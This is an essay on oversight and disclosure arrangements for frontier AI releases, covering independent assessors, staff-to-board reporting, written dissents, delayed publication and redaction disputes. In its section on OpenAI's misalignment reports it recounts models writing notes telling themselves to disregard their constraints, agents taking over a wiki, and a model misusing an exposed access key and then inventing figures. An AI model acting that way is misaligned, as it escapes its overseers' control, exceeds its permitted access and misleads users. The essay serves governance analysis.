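An independent reviewer can examine the evidence and report conclusions to readers who can't see it. METR does this at Anthropic, within the limits on access and publication that apply to embedded evaluators. This keeps the evidence confidential, but everyone else has to trust the reviewer's competence and independence.

The evidence that auditors' independence matters is unusually good. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to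 report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of payment mattered. Remeasuring pollution is also much easier than rechecking a judgement about what an AI model might do.

The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes a proposal to add independent assessors to the US government's review of new models. Under the June executive order, the NSA helps to write the secret tests and then decides alone which models meet the threshold. The assessors would be federally funded research and development centres, which universities or non-profits usually run. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, already do classified work, and their contracts restrict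 what they can accept from private companies.

A developer would give one of these centres access to its model. The centre would test the model in a secure environment, keep complete logs and send the government a classified report. For each standard, the centre would report the model as above the threshold, not above it, or undetermined. The NSA's director would still make the final decision. The proposed budget is $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million in each later year, with a one-year pilot as the alternative if the money isn't available.

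The "undetermined" verdict is a good idea. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that 20% of systems are dangerous and that release breaks even when the chance of danger is one in eleven (about 9%).

| Verdict | Share of dangerous systems | Share of safe systems | Chance that a system with this verdict is dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exceeds the threshold | 60% | 5% | 75% |
| Undetermined | 30% | 25% | 23% |
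| Does not exceed it | 10% | 70% | 3.4% |

If the centre had to answer yes or no and counted the undetermined systems as passes, the chance that a passed system is dangerous would rise from 3.4% to 9.5%, which is too high for a pass to justify release.

The proposal is weaker on independence from the government. The centres it names depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so a centre that contradicted the NSA would be contradicting part of its sponsor. The proposal's main precedent is FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors check cloud services and government officials then decide whether to accept the risk. But cloud companies generally hire and pay those assessors, so FedRAMP provides little evidence about the benefit of public funding. The centre's report would also be classified, so it would inform the NSA but not the public, though publishing only the verdict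 would fix much of that problem.

The Federation of American Scientists' page also suggests that NIST, the government's standards institute, publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get models early. Publishing these criteria would reveal nothing about the tests. A federal cybersecurity partnership set up in 2021 never published clear membership criteria, and its advisory committee later told the agency in charge to clarify them.

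### A direct line from staff to the board

A board can ask only about problems it suspects. It may learn of other problems if employees can write to a board committee without going through the managers whose project is in question. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron fraud, requires a similar channel for complaints about accounting. The audit committees of listed companies must set up a way for staff to submit them confidentially and anonymously.

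California's SB 53 extends the idea to AI. Large developers must let employees who work on the most serious safety risks report a catastrophic danger anonymously, and must update those who report on the investigation every month. At least once a quarter, developers must also share the reports with their directors, except any director accused in them. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

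Astra's rollout began two days after OpenAI named it a Critical model, so a quarterly report, the legal minimum, could reach the board after customers had been using the model for months. The law's special protection also covers only people whose job involves these risks. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking.

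OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats AI safety concerns as a separate category, counts retaliation as misconduct and asks people to report even if they are unsure. Under the policy, contractors should usually go to their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency. This is an odd rule for contractors worried about a model's behaviour, because their employer may be a staffing firm.

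When more people know about an alarming result, both a leak and a report to the board become more likely. If 20 people know and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the board hears about it 88% of the time. If fear of retaliation cuts each person's chance to 2%, that falls to 33%. Compartments have a similar effect. If only five people know, and each still has a 10% chance of reporting the result, the board hears about it 41% of the time.

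But false alarms add up in the same way. If each of the 20 has a 2% chance of reporting a danger that isn't there, a third of sound releases will produce a complaint. The board therefore needs someone who can investigate complaints quickly. OpenAI's directors had no such person in 2023, and acted on a memo that its writer had only partly checked.

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) that American companies whose staff made more use of internal hotlines later paid fewer and smaller government fines. This is only weak evidence that hotlines prevent harm, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws.

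### Attaching a written dissent

Advisory groups often present their recommendation to senior decision-makers as a single view. A company could let any member attach a page explaining why they disagree and what evidence would change their mind, and forbid anyone to summarise it. Under a rule like this, the officials who approved Challenger's launch would have read the Thiokol engineers' objections. The rule takes almost no effort to follow, and the dissent can stay as confidential as the rest of the report.

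The rule does nothing if nobody wants to object. The usual remedy is to appoint a critic, or devil's advocate, but people who really disagree seem to do the job better. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001) that a genuine minority stimulated better thinking than any of three kinds of appointed critic. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) ran an experiment in which groups drawn from 201 employees and managers chose what to read before a decision. Groups tend to pick material that supports what they already favour, and real disagreement reduced this tendency more than an appointed critic did.

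Dissent may help even when the dissenter is wrong. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a hidden-profile task with four job candidates. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that started out divided did better, even if none of their members had favoured the best candidate, apparently because they discussed the candidates more thoroughly. Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit from disagreement, so the effect probably depends on the task.

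In all these experiments the dissenter was in the room and could respond to the others. If the dissent is only a page at the end of a report, a busy executive may skip it, and the dissenter can't respond to objections. The dissenter should therefore be able to attend the meeting where executives decide.

Who sits on the panel also matters. The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee consists of governors in Washington and the presidents of regional reserve banks. *How natural language processing will improve central bank* reports that governors cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, only four of them after 1993. The regional presidents cast 72 in that later period. One of several possible reasons is that the presidents have the backing of their own institutions, while the governors work alongside the chairman every day. An outside specialist on a risk panel would be more like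 the presidents than the governors.

### Publishing after a fixed delay

A company could promise to publish records after a set period, since some secrets become less sensitive over time. Attack code does much less damage once most people have installed the patch, and a training method loses its value once rivals have caught up. The delay protects information while it is most dangerous, and the promise gives decision-makers a reason to behave as if someone will eventually check. But publication comes too late to change the decision, and people may speak less freely if they expect the records to be published.

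In 1993 the Federal Reserve decided to publish transcripts of its interest-rate committee's meetings five years after each meeting, which created a natural experiment on that last point. Staff had recorded the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed that the tapes were later erased, until Alan Greenspan, the chairman, revealed that October that the Fed had kept transcripts. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

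*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) compares what 19 members said in the four years before the change with what they said in the four years after. At each meeting, members discussed the economy using prepared statements, and then discussed more spontaneously what to do about interest rates.

| Average per member | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
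| --- | --- | --- |
| Words spoken | +9.5% | +29.9% |
| Separate statements | −10% (could be chance) | −15.7% |
| Questions | −2.5% (could be chance) | −29.4% |
| Numbers cited | +53.2% | +44.6% |

Members came with more data and gave longer speeches, but they talked to each other less. Some of this might have happened anyway because the economy changed in those years. The Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly, which could have removed short interjections.

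To address this, Hansen and colleagues also compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Newer members are still building their reputations, so publication should affect them more. Relative to their colleagues, they cited more numbers and raised a wider range of topics in the prepared discussion than before. In the policy discussion, they asked fewer questions, kept to a narrower range of topics and became less likely to express disagreement with Greenspan. A test using a made-up date in 1990 found no comparable pattern.

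Yet the newer members became more influential. The topics they raised better predicted what their colleagues, including Greenspan, discussed later, so the extra preparation seems to have mattered at least as much as the conformity. But this measures whether colleagues picked up a topic, not whether the committee set better interest rates.

This suggests that an AI company should treat the two kinds of discussion differently. It could promise to publish the panel's prepared papers and written dissents, where the prospect of readers seems to encourage better work, and keep no verbatim record of the conversation. Waiting five years to publish would be far too long. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every six months, it grows about a thousandfold in five years. Most of the people who made the decision may also have left by then.

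### OpenAI's misbehaviour reports

OpenAI has adopted a system with delays of days instead of years. On 16 September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six reports. The company uses "misalignment" to mean behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits.

NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* recounts a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew and chose not to disclose this. OpenAI replied that the episode wasn't a security incident. That may be right, but the episode also shows a gap in the rules, because the deadlines in the EU's code of practice cover security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of AI agents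 doesn't clearly fit either category.

Any employee may now flag a case, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The safety and alignment teams then investigate what happened, whether it affected anyone outside and whether to tell the public. They put each case on one of three tracks:

- If a case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI aims to publish it within six business days.
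- If it needs a minor investigation, the target is 12 business days.
- If it needs a larger investigation, for example because OpenAI has to notify someone outside the company, there is no fixed deadline.

*Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) describes an unreleased model related to Astra that added unauthorised instructions to its "compaction summaries", the notes a model writes so that it can carry on with a long task. Some of the notes told it to disregard its constraints, and OpenAI found 27 of them. In another case, which Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* also covers, a model looked for earnings figures using someone's exposed access key without permission, failed to find them, and made them up.

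Before OpenAI set its new targets, the delays were much longer. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, one case dated from October 2025, eleven months before publication, and another from April. Meeting the targets would greatly shorten such delays. But The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack would have gone to the large-investigation track. That track has no deadline, even though it covers the incidents outsiders most need to hear about. OpenAI could fix this by promising a short notice within a few days and the full report later.

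The framework is also voluntary. OpenAI's staff decide what to publish, and the company can revise the rules at any time. It plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators, and is working on a way to report incidents to the US government. OpenAI also warns that the reports describe individual cases and don't show how often models misbehave, which a board needs to know. A board can do little with a figure like 27 summaries unless it also knows how many summaries the investigators checked.

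### When a claim of secrecy should give way

All these arrangements need a way to settle disputes about what a company may withhold. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) propose one for algorithms that make decisions about people, such as which applicants get a loan. Companies usually defend secrecy by saying that applicants would game the system or competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg treat the company as an agent that is supposed to serve the public but has its own interests, so they don't think anyone should accept these reasons at face value.

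One proposed test for how much a company must disclose starts with its algorithm's mistakes. A lender's algorithm can wrongly refuse good borrowers or wrongly accept bad ones, and it can do either more often to some groups than to others. Publishing these error rates reveals very little about how the algorithm works, so the risk of gaming or copying is not a good reason to hide them. If the errors are mostly of one kind, or fall mostly on one group, the law should presume that the company has to disclose more. The company can rebut the presumption by explaining the pattern. If it can't, it has to reveal more, though not necessarily to everyone, because applicants, competitors and the general public use the information for different purposes.

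The test could apply to redactions too. Suppose a reviewer compares a company's public safety reports with the full versions and finds ten misleading passages. If these were honest mistakes, about half should make the models look safer than they are and half more dangerous. If the direction of each were a coin toss, the chance that nine or more would make the models look safer is only about 1%. That result would justify making the company defend each remaining redaction.

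Companies must be able to rebut the presumption, because an innocent one could also produce a lopsided pattern. Redaction for security mostly removes alarming material, which makes the rest look safer. The company could show the reviewer that the missing passages contained attack methods, but it would have a harder time explaining why it removed a low score on a safety test.

The main difficulty is the small number of cases. A lender makes thousands of decisions a year, while an AI company releases a handful of major models, so a reviewer may wait years for a clear pattern.

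### One release, five audiences

Suppose a company's evaluators find that a new model can break into 14 of 20 well-defended test networks, using two unpatched flaws in common software. The company hopes to release the model to selected security firms eight weeks later. The company's written threshold for a dangerous cyber capability is breaking into half of the networks.

| Audience | What it reads | When (days after testing ends) | Who can object to a redaction |
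| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk panel | All results and logs, and who would get access, but not the commercial case | Day 0 | Any member, to a board committee |
| Executives | The panel's finding and any dissent, then the commercial case, but no attack code | Day 10 | The chief executive, to the panel's chair |
| Board | The same papers as the executives, and any concerns from staff | Day 10, before the executives decide | Any director, who can ask the outside reviewer to check the passage |
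| Regulator | The full report without attack code | Day 20 | The regulator, using its legal powers |
| Public | The conclusion, the threshold, the reviewer's verdict and a list of redactions, with technical details after software makers have patched the flaws | Day 56, then about day 120 | The outside reviewer, who can publish the objection |

The makers of the faulty software aren't among the five audiences, but evaluators should tell them about the flaws first, on day 0, without waiting for anyone's approval.

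The panel finds by four votes to one that the model is over the threshold but that a limited release would be acceptable with strong safeguards. It reports that the true success rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, because the model was tested on only 20 networks. In an attached dissent, the fifth member points out that four of the six failures happened when a tool crashed, so the model might have succeeded on 18 of the 20. She wants the evaluators to repeat those tests before anyone approves a release.

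The executives learn this before they open a forecast showing that a short delay would lose a large contract. They may still release the system, but they have to write down why they think the dissenter is wrong, and the board has both her page and their answer. Repeating four tests might take only a few days, so a director could reasonably ask why the release can't wait.

Neither group needs the attack code to have this argument. If six people hold the code and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, giving it to another 24 executives, directors and officials would raise the chance of a leak from about 6% to 26%. Telling those 24 people only the result would add far less risk if hundreds of employees already knew it.

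Suppose the executives want to remove the four-to-one vote from the public version, citing security. The reviewer objects that a vote count doesn't help anyone attack a network. The executives might argue more convincingly that members will stop dissenting if the public can identify them, which would justify leaving out the names. If they also want to cut the figure of 14 out of 20 because it would encourage rivals, they have a stronger case, and could publish "more than half" with a note that the reviewer has seen the exact number.

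The plan gives nobody outside the company the power to stop the release. An early report still helps regulators, because without it they would start reading only after customers had the model.

The dates in the table count from the end of testing, so the public learns the conclusion on day 56 even if the company has cancelled the release. If the dates counted back from the launch, a company that used the model internally but never released it would never have to tell the regulator or the public anything.
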